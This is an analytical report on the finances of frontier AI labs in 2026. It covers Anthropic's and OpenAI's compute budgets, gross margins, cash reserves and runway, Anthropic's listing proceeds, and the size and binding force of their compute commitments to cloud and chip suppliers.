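If the $2.4 billion was all for compute, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of total compute spending, was left for R&D and any other uses, such as serving free users. R&D compute spending was therefore probably somewhat below $6.5 billion.

The $2.4 billion may not cover all inference either. It implies a gross margin of 85%, compared with the 40% that Epoch AI used for 2025. Some of the improvement may be real, since revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while serving costs grew 135%. Some of it may reflect where Anthropic records the cost of serving free users.

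The figure for Anthropic's total recorded costs is more reliable than the breakdown. Revenue covered 96% of that total in the first half, and operations brought in more cash than they used, so customers paid for essentially all of the company's running costs, including R&D.

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That share was up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of capacity it had bought on short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

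Even so, Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.7 billion in cash that quarter, because some of its largest costs required no payment. Most of the capital it raised in 2026 has therefore gone into its reserve, which can help pay for future compute contracts.

### OpenAI's compute budget

OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites. Compute was about half of the total. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts R&D compute at $8.3 billion and inference at about $8.8 billion.

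OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its internal forecasts from early in the year assigned $32 billion to training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion for training.

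If "training" covers all R&D compute, OpenAI planned to spend 64% of its 2026 compute budget on R&D ($32 billion of $50 billion), up from about half in 2025. The two dollar figures come from different sources but are roughly consistent. OpenAI forecast 2026 revenue of $30 billion and future gross margins of at least 52%, which implies at most about $14 billion of inference spending. Adding the $32 billion for training brings the total close to $50 billion. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar shift from inference to training across labs as AI systems come closer to improving themselves.

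OpenAI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of how much cash it will burn. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. By the third quarter of 2025 that forecast was $17 billion, and in early 2026 it was $25 billion. Over the same revisions, the forecast for 2027 rose from $20 billion to $57 billion. The latest revision also raised forecast revenue through 2030 by about 27%, so the cost of training and running models must have risen by more than the extra revenue. One reason was that OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand in 2025 exceeded its expectations. Its gross margin fell to 33%, below its target of 46%.

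Sales have since grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, had passed $40 billion by August 2026. A full year of revenue at that rate would still be $10 billion less than OpenAI's compute budget, before staff costs. On these figures, investors are still paying for a large part of its R&D.

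Anthropic's compute spending is catching up with OpenAI's. It has been growing about fourfold a year while OpenAI's has grown threefold, and at the third-quarter rate it comes to nearly $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### Costs that are hard to classify

A lab's gross margin can depend heavily on whether inference for free users counts as a cost of serving customers. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025 and around $4 billion on free users, according to press reports that Sevilla and colleagues use. Its reported gross margin of 33% includes both costs. If only inference for paying users were counted, the margin would be about 66%, close to an ordinary software company's.

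The argument for the higher figure is that free use works as advertising. OpenAI may have treated it that way, since it reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, after an earlier report of $300 million for all of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues think the $2 billion includes free users' inference. If they are right, adding it to an inference total that already covers free users would count their inference twice. When estimating how much capital a lab needs, it is safest to count free users' inference once, as a cost of serving, because the lab has to pay for it however it is classified.

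The same rented chips can also serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, at the same price. Some research consists of running a finished model, for example to generate synthetic training data. This is technically inference, but it belongs in R&D because no customer receives the output.

Dividing a lab's computing bill between research and serving customers requires the lab's own usage records, which outsiders rarely see. When demand rises suddenly, the lab can move chips from research to customers, which changes the split but not the bill. If it rents extra chips instead, as OpenAI did in 2025, the bill rises and research can continue.

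Labs pay much of their staff costs in shares, which uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. OpenAI granted employees $6 billion of stock in 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter stock pay came to $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Without stock pay and the donation-matching charges, Anthropic's operating margin for the quarter would be 15% instead of −3%.

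Stock pay should count as an expense when judging whether a lab's business is profitable, but not when estimating how much cash the lab needs. It can still lead to cash costs later, because a lab whose shares lose value may have to pay staff more in cash.

### Whether a model earns back its development cost

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that each model earns enough to cover its own development. On this view, their companies have lost money because they were already paying for a larger successor. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model, which earns $2 billion the next year after serving costs. If the lab spends $4 billion on the successor in that second year, it loses $2 billion that year, even though the first model made a $1 billion profit.

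If a lab's revenue covers its current spending, including R&D, it needs outside capital mainly to expand R&D, and it could stop raising money by holding R&D steady. Otherwise, it needs investors' money just to maintain R&D at its current level.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted everything it sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of around $2 billion. Staff who ran the products cost another $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even before R&D, and paying Microsoft its roughly 20% share of revenue probably produced a loss.

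OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release. The model's $2 billion of gross profit fell about $3 billion short of that, even before subtracting staff costs, marketing and Microsoft's share. The main reason was the model's short life, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The size of the shortfall depends on which R&D is counted toward GPT-5. Counting only four months of R&D is cautious, since earlier reasoning models also contributed to GPT-5. But some of the same work will help later models, so assigning all of it to GPT-5 makes the shortfall look larger. Including GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, brings gross profit to about $4 billion by February 2026 and R&D to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues think a few more months of sales might close that gap.

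They also argue that a model can be worth developing even if it loses money, because it attracts customers and helps the lab raise money for a more profitable successor. Uber lost a total of $32.5 billion before its first profitable year. This is a reason for investors to accept losses, but anyone who uses it concedes that GPT-5 itself lost money.

Anthropic's 2026 results support Amodei's claim more strongly. In the first half, revenue covered nearly all of the company's costs, including R&D on models not yet on sale. Compute spending was growing so fast that this R&D almost certainly cost much more than the R&D for the models customers were using. If Anthropic had spent only as much on R&D as it had spent developing those earlier models, it would probably have made a profit.

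However, that result came during exceptional growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when price cuts and contract discounts reduced it by about $600 million. If competition pushes prices down further or leads labs to replace models sooner, each model will have less time to earn back a larger development cost.

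## How much cash labs hold and how long it lasts

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held about $132 billion and OpenAI more than $100 billion. Anthropic's operations were adding to its reserve, while OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion over the year. A reserve therefore means little without the rate at which the lab is using it up. Dividing one by the other gives the runway, which is how long the money would last:

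**runway = reserve ÷ cash burn per year**

The invented lab from earlier ended its year with $8 billion after burning $4 billion, a two-year runway at that rate. But its cloud contract will cost another $2 billion a year from January. If nothing else changes, its burn will rise to $6 billion a year and the money will run out after 16 months.

Published balances for the same lab can differ because they refer to different dates, or because some include only cash while others also include short-term investments or unused credit. Estimates of how long a lab's money will last should exclude unused credit, because a lab in trouble may not meet the lender's conditions.

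### Anthropic before its listing

Commentators on Anthropic's October prospectus gave different figures for its reserve. Mowshowitz put it at $131 billion, compared with $141 billion raised. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Most of the gap arises because the figures are from different dates. The accounts in the October prospectus ran only to 30 June, according to Rijo, so $122 billion is the balance on that date. On 30 September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). The total of $131.9 billion is very close to Mowshowitz's figure.

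Anthropic didn't file its full September accounts until 2 November, five days after Mowshowitz's post. But the October prospectus contained some September figures, such as customer numbers, so he may have found a newer balance there.

A difference in definition is a weaker explanation. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September, and adding that to the June balance would give about $137 billion. The credit does explain a third figure, the $146.6 billion of "liquidity" that Nolan reports for 30 September. Anthropic had arranged a new credit facility over the summer, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the facility would exceed its target of roughly $10 billion.

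The estimate of how much capital Anthropic has used also depends on the date of the balance. Using June's balance raises it from about $10 billion to $19 billion, which would be too high if some of the $141 billion arrived during the summer.

Anthropic's reserve grew by about $10 billion between June and September, and operations supplied only $2.7 billion of that. Investors or lenders probably provided the other $7 billion or so, plus whatever Anthropic spent on equipment.

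Anthropic generated more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion and its capital spending was $482 million, leaving $3.45 billion. Over nine months, operations brought in $6.6 billion. A lab in that position would not run out of cash, since its reserve would grow even without new investors.

Anthropic's low capital spending may not last. Tully notes that Anthropic used to rent capacity that a partner had paid for and installed, but has started to buy chips and equip some data centres itself. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic has also promised suppliers far more money than it holds, so its cash flow in early 2026 is a poor guide to how much it will need later.

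Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, ranks Anthropic's reserve at the end of June, before the listing, as the third largest of any non-bank company, behind Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The ranking depends on the date and on how reserves are defined. Amazon, which ranks below Anthropic on this list, held $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March.

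### What the listing added

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees from its November listing and an accompanying share sale, well above the $81.3 billion reported in articles such as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic was selling 956.4 million shares, worth $79.4 billion at the offer price of $83, out of the 980 million in the headline figure (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold the rest for almost $2 billion.

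The underwriting banks also exercised in full their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic. By the time the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic had sold $91.6 billion of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). On the same day it sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

| Part of the sale | Total | To Anthropic | To existing shareholders |
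|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the headline figure | $81.3 billion | $79.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Banks' option | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion | – |
| Private sale | $26.0 billion | $26.0 billion | – |
| All | $119.5 billion | $117.6 billion | $2.0 billion |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, 34% above the offer price of $83. The gain went to the investors who had bought at the offer price, so it added nothing to Anthropic's reserve.

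Adding $117.6 billion to September's balance gives $249.5 billion. Anthropic's actual balance after the listing depends on the banks' fees and its cash flow since September, but it was probably close to $250 billion. If Anthropic started to burn $45 billion a year, as OpenAI expects to do in 2026, $250 billion would last about five and a half years.

### OpenAI's reserve and losses

OpenAI's reserve was just over $73 billion at the end of March 2026. By the end of September it had passed $100 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026).

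The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports OpenAI's first-quarter results. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue and an "adjusted" operating loss for the next two quarters. The adjusted loss excludes stock pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

| OpenAI in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
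|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss without stock pay | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Stock pay | 2.3 | Not reported | 2.6 |
| Operating loss with stock pay | 9.3 | Not reported | 13.5 |
| Cash burn | 3.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reserve at end of quarter | 73 | Not reported | Over 100 |

The $7.0 billion for the first quarter is the operating loss minus stock pay, and OpenAI's own adjusted figure may differ slightly.

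OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But OpenAI's reserve has to cover the total loss, which still rose by $0.8 billion.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The 2026 figure is about 80% above the $25 billion OpenAI forecast in February and more than five times the $8 billion it burned in 2025.

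OpenAI has since lowered its forecast for 2027, when early in 2026 it expected to burn $57 billion. Its forecast for 2026 and 2027 together has therefore risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so the main change is that OpenAI expects to burn the money sooner. The new forecast depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027.

### How long OpenAI's cash would last

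OpenAI's March reserve would have lasted almost five years at its first-quarter burn of $3.7 billion ($14.8 billion a year), but about 19 months at the $45 billion it now expects to burn in 2026.

Even the higher rate understates recent spending, because the $45 billion forecast includes a first quarter with lower spending. To reach that total, spending must average $13.8 billion in each of the other three quarters, or $55 billion a year.

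| Rate of cash burn | Per year | Runway from $73 billion in March | Runway from $100 billion in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $14.8 billion | 4.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Forecast for 2027 | $40 billion | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Forecast for 2026 | $45 billion | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| Implied average, April to December 2026 | $55 billion | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Estimates of how long OpenAI's cash will last differ by a factor of almost four depending on the burn rate used, but by only about a third depending on which date's balance is used, even though OpenAI added at least $27 billion to its reserve between the two dates.

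As of June, OpenAI would need no new funding in the near term if its cash burn stayed at the first-quarter level, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*. But in September it was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026).

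### Where runway estimates go wrong

**A balance taken just after a funding round** includes the new money, but the latest burn rate dates from before the lab could spend it. Dividing the balance by that rate can overstate how long the cash will last, because labs raise money in order to spend more. OpenAI received about $37 billion during the first quarter, much of it on the last day, and without that money its reserve would have fallen to about $36 billion. Its $3.7 billion burn reflects what it spent while running on its old funds.

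Anthropic's June balance has the same weakness because it followed a $65 billion round in late May. Any estimate that compares its reserve after the listing with its cash flow before the listing will have this weakness too. A better estimate compares a new balance with forecast spending after the round. Where no forecast exists, using the balance just before a round gives a lower, more cautious estimate.

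Estimating a lab's runway from its operating loss instead of its cash burn can make the runway look too short. OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter was $9.3 billion, two and a half times its cash burn. At that rate of cash burn, its March reserve would last almost five years. Dividing the reserve by the operating loss instead gives just under two years, and dividing it by the net loss of $21.3 billion gives ten months, although $12.4 billion of the net loss came from revaluing investors' rights and used no cash.

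Stock pay explains $2.3 billion of the $5.6 billion gap between the operating loss and the cash burn. The rest probably came from other costs that required no payment that quarter, advance payments from customers, and bills that were not yet due.

OpenAI's operating loss may understate its cash burn for 2026 as a whole. Its losses excluding stock pay were about $28 billion in the first nine months. To match a burn of $45 billion, the fourth-quarter loss would have to be $17 billion, far above the third quarter's $10.9 billion. OpenAI is more likely to be paying for things not yet recorded in its profit and loss account, such as equipment or compute it will use later. 金融界 lists a custom chip, code-named Jalapeño, and consumer devices among the projects raising its spending.

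Assuming a constant burn rate overstates the runway of a lab whose burn is growing. OpenAI's burn in the first quarter was three times what it had been a year earlier. If it had kept tripling each year, starting from $14.8 billion in the year after March 2026, it would have reached $44.4 billion in the second year, leaving less than $14 billion of the $73 billion reserve. At the third year's rate of $133 billion, that would have lasted about five weeks. The runway would have been a little over two years, less than half as long as at a constant burn rate.

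OpenAI's February forecast implied an average burn of $7.1 billion a quarter for the rest of 2026, nearly twice the first-quarter figure.

### A year-by-year estimate for OpenAI

The best approach is to take each year's expected burn from the reserve in turn. OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion. If its investors have paid everything due from the spring round except Amazon's last $35 billion, it has received $87 billion since. In billions of dollars, this gives:

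- End of 2026: 40 + 87 − 45 = 82
- End of 2027: 82 − 40 = 42

These figures exclude any new borrowing and the round that OpenAI is still trying to close. They also imply that its burn rises steeply at the end of 2026. If OpenAI had more than $100 billion in September, it burned at most about $23 billion in the previous six months. It would then have to burn at least $18 billion in the fourth quarter, about five times as much as in the first. If OpenAI received other money over the summer, it could have burned more by September, and its fourth-quarter burn would be smaller.

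The remaining $42 billion would last until early 2029 if OpenAI kept burning $40 billion a year. But *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) cites a July presentation in which OpenAI forecast a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that forecast still holds, OpenAI will burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year, and the money will run out around August 2028.

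The estimate is very sensitive to revenue. Forecast revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply that OpenAI will spend about $145 billion in 2027. If revenue were 10% below the forecast and spending didn't change, the burn would rise by $10.5 billion, or about a quarter. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the burn would be $75 billion and OpenAI would end 2027 with $7 billion, though it would presumably cut spending or raise money long before then.

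The $20 billion round and Amazon's $35 billion would extend OpenAI's runway from August 2028 to about the middle of 2029, if it burns $64 billion a year. But Amazon's payment may have to wait for OpenAI's listing. In June a source told Reuters that the listing could come as early as September (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*), but OpenAI now plans it for the first half of 2027.

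OpenAI could also borrow, but this would be expensive because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating. Dina reports that two investors expect OpenAI may have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves quickly. At a lower valuation, OpenAI would have to sell a larger share of the company to raise the same amount, though the lower valuation would not by itself make its cash run out sooner.

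### SpaceX and smaller labs

xAI has no runway of its own because it spends SpaceX's money. If nothing else came in, SpaceX's $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September would cover its AI segment's capital spending for only about nine months at the third-quarter rate. In practice the AI segment has revenue, SpaceX's other businesses bring in money too, and the company can borrow or sell more shares.

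The balance is less than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, although the company may have repaid debt or moved some of the money into securities that the balance doesn't include. SpaceX's finances had already worsened in the first quarter, after it absorbed xAI, according to a news summary in The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*.

The accounts from MiniMax's and Z.ai's Hong Kong listings show roughly how quickly the two companies use money. MiniMax's costs exceeded its revenue by about $29 million a month in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's by about $47 million a month in the first half of the year. At those rates, each $1 billion in reserves would last MiniMax about 34 months and Z.ai about 21.

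These rates are based on recorded costs, so they may differ from cash burn. They also predate the listings, which gave both companies more to spend. Still, OpenAI's expected burn for 2026 is about 50 times the two companies' combined annualized shortfall for 2025.

Outsiders know much less about private developers such as Mistral, in France, and Safe Superintelligence, a lab that set out to develop superintelligence before selling products. Funding announcements show how much such a lab has raised but not how fast it spends. Burn is simpler to calculate for a lab with no customers, because it equals everything the lab spends.

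A new lab with $3 billion that spends $300 million a year on a small staff and rented chips would have a runway of ten years. If it then rents another $1.2 billion of compute a year to train a frontier model, its runway falls to two years. A lab like this can wait a long time before it scales up its research, but once it does, it needs either a product or new investors fairly quickly.

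## How much of the cash is already promised to suppliers

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for $900.9 billion of future payments, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is more than three times the roughly $250 billion it held after its listing. But the contracts run for almost twenty years, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Revenue from customers should cover much of that.

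To judge whether a reserve is free to use, compare it with the payments the lab can't avoid in a stated period, after allowing for revenue. The remainder is the uncommitted reserve:

**uncommitted reserve = reserve − (promised payments − revenue left after other costs)**

If the revenue left after paying staff and other costs exceeds the payments promised to suppliers, the whole reserve is free. Suppose a lab holds $120 billion and owes suppliers $100 billion in each of the next two years. If it has $40 billion of revenue left each year after other costs, it falls $60 billion short each year and needs its whole reserve to pay suppliers. With $70 billion left each year, half of the reserve would be free.

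### What each kind of contract obliges a lab to pay

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab pays for the capacity it has reserved even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

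| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | True-up |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | True-up. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

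Spread evenly over each contract's term, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year. Suppliers earn the money only as they deliver working capacity, so if a data centre is late, the lab's actual bills are lower and it has more cash but less compute than planned.

Other contracts bind the lab only if the supplier meets a condition. Anthropic has agreed to rent capacity from Lambda and Nscale, two smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility, and that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing.

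Under an equipment lease, a lab rents chips instead of a cloud service. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in buildings that partners run for it, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Labs commit to buildings and power for longer than they commit to chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts last 20 years, with annual price increases. Anthropic will still be paying for these sites after several generations of chips have been replaced. These contracts also pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, so the final bill could exceed any figure in the filing.

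### Leases that other companies finance

A lab can lease chips even if nobody would lend it the money to buy them. Anthropic leases some of its Google chips from the financing company mentioned earlier. Anthropic's rent repays that company's $35 billion of debt, and if the rent stops, the lenders can turn to Broadcom for up to $29 billion.

Broadcom and Google make the debt cheaper by agreeing to absorb some of the losses, without supplying the money themselves. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing. Lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a change in technology or regulation, while Broadcom and Google have longer histories and more varied income. Both companies also sell more when labs install more of Google's chips.

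The guarantee protects the lenders and takes nothing off Anthropic's bill. When calculating Anthropic's uncommitted reserve, the rent therefore counts in full.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money for chip rent, which lets Anthropic keep more cash in the near term but leaves it owing more later. The loans are made under notes worth up to $42 billion, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If interest compounds once a year, $10 billion borrowed this way grows to about $15.4 billion after five years.

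Forlini also lists up to $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The Amazon figure supports the earlier inference that Amazon's staged investment has shrunk from $20 billion to $15 billion.

### How little the SpaceX contract binds

Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. But Anthropic could end it at any time with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). It therefore owed only the next three months' fees, which were $3.75 billion, or about 8% of the total.

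According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus added an initial three-month period before either side could give notice. So even at the start, Anthropic was bound for only about six months, which would have cost at most $7.5 billion.

The two companies have since enlarged the deal. A September draft of Anthropic's prospectus put it at up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By October the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Monthly fees will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can still cancel with 90 days' notice, but it can't give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic could therefore be out of both by the end of May 2027.

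The binding part can be estimated from Anthropic's filing of 2 November, which put payments due in the following year at $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attribute about $45.8 billion of this to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. That leaves $19.7 billion, roughly what SpaceX would receive by the earliest exit dates. If this estimate is right, only about a sixth of the $120.5 billion is binding, and Anthropic's published total may leave out most of the rest.

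Leaving SpaceX would be legally easy for Anthropic, but it can't give up so much capacity until it has a replacement. In the third quarter, an unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The amount matches what Anthropic spent on short-term compute, which was about half of its compute bill.

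SpaceX can also use the clause. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argues that if compute becomes scarcer, SpaceX could end the agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Elon Musk replied that both sides bear risk, since SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap.

A lab therefore must pay the fees under such a contract only until the earliest date it can exit, but a forecast of its spending should include them for as long as it is likely to need the compute.

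### Why reports of Anthropic's prospectus disagree

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total of its commitments blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and included different ones.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted Anthropic's purchases of cloud computing and reached a total of $475 billion. Four suppliers account for $389.9 billion of that: SpaceX ($120.5 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Although Kahn describes the total as "at least" $475 billion, it includes the most Anthropic might pay SpaceX, much of which Anthropic can cancel.

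Kahn put the total, including chip leases, at as much as $750 billion. Adding the $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct to the $475 billion gives only about $600 billion. The remaining $150 billion matches the top of a $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for extra capacity on Google's chips from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic left that estimate out of its own table of obligations.

Tully counted seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, worth a total of $630 billion. About 70% of this, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. SpaceX's $120.5 billion would account for nearly two thirds of the remaining $189 billion.

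Forlini put Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in contracts and the same estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips. She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but that can't be right, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of minimum purchases and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub.

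Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion is the closest to the total Anthropic later filed. It is also close to the sum of three figures in the October prospectus, about $832 billion: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases not yet started, and about $245 billion of obligations added after June. However, Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap and shouldn't simply be added.

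| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The part of the $630 billion that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases, including SpaceX |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | Contracts plus estimated future use of Google's chips |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases, apparently with the top estimate for Google's chips |
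| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Approximate total of all commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's filing of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's filing of 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use, but it includes contracts that may never lead to a payment. Contracts worth $213.8 billion either depend on an unmet condition, such as a supplier obtaining finance or a permit, or can already be terminated. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, firmly committed.

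Removing the $213.8 billion in uncertain contracts barely changes what Anthropic owes in the near term, since only $4.3 billion of it is due by September 2027. The timing of payments makes a bigger difference, because Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion between 2031 and 2045.

### OpenAI's changing totals

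OpenAI publishes no comparable schedule. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion for compute spending through 2030, which has since risen to about $750 billion.

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion came mostly from ending the count about three years earlier. If the $1.4 trillion were spread evenly over eight years, $875 billion would fall in the first five, so the shorter period alone would explain $525 billion of the $800 billion difference. It would explain more if spending rises over time, as OpenAI expects.

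The two figures also measure different things. The $1.4 trillion was the approximate cost of all the data centre capacity OpenAI had announced, including some based on letters of intent, while the $600 billion was what OpenAI planned to spend.

Both totals end in 2030, so the rise to $750 billion must have other causes than a longer period, and new contracts explain at least part of it. The $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's Amazon contract, announced at the end of February, would add about $60 billion by 2030 if the payments are spread evenly. Some of the rest may reflect a different forecast, because other internal projections from early 2026 already put the cost of training and running models through 2030 at $665 billion.

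Neither total shows how much OpenAI owes. A spending plan includes purchases OpenAI can still drop and leaves out contracted payments due after 2030.

### Checking a lab's figures against its suppliers' filings

Some of the best evidence of how much OpenAI has promised its suppliers is the backlog they report, which is the value of signed contracts for services they have yet to deliver. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $281 billion. OpenAI also has $138 billion of contracts with Amazon, which brings the total for the two suppliers to about $419 billion, though some of it falls due after 2030.

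Backlogs can also show how much a supplier depends on one lab. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals 19% of that.

Suppliers' filings can reveal contracts that a lab doesn't name in its own. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and data centre hosts, and found 18 relationships, only four of which both parties named. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus does not name.

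However, the $11.6 billion shouldn't be added to Anthropic's $900.9 billion. That total covers all of its commitments, whether or not Anthropic names the supplier, so it should already include Akamai. Suppliers' filings are more useful for showing what makes up the total. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf, a data centre company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky that it will deliver in 2027 and 2028, so a large rent bill should begin roughly then.

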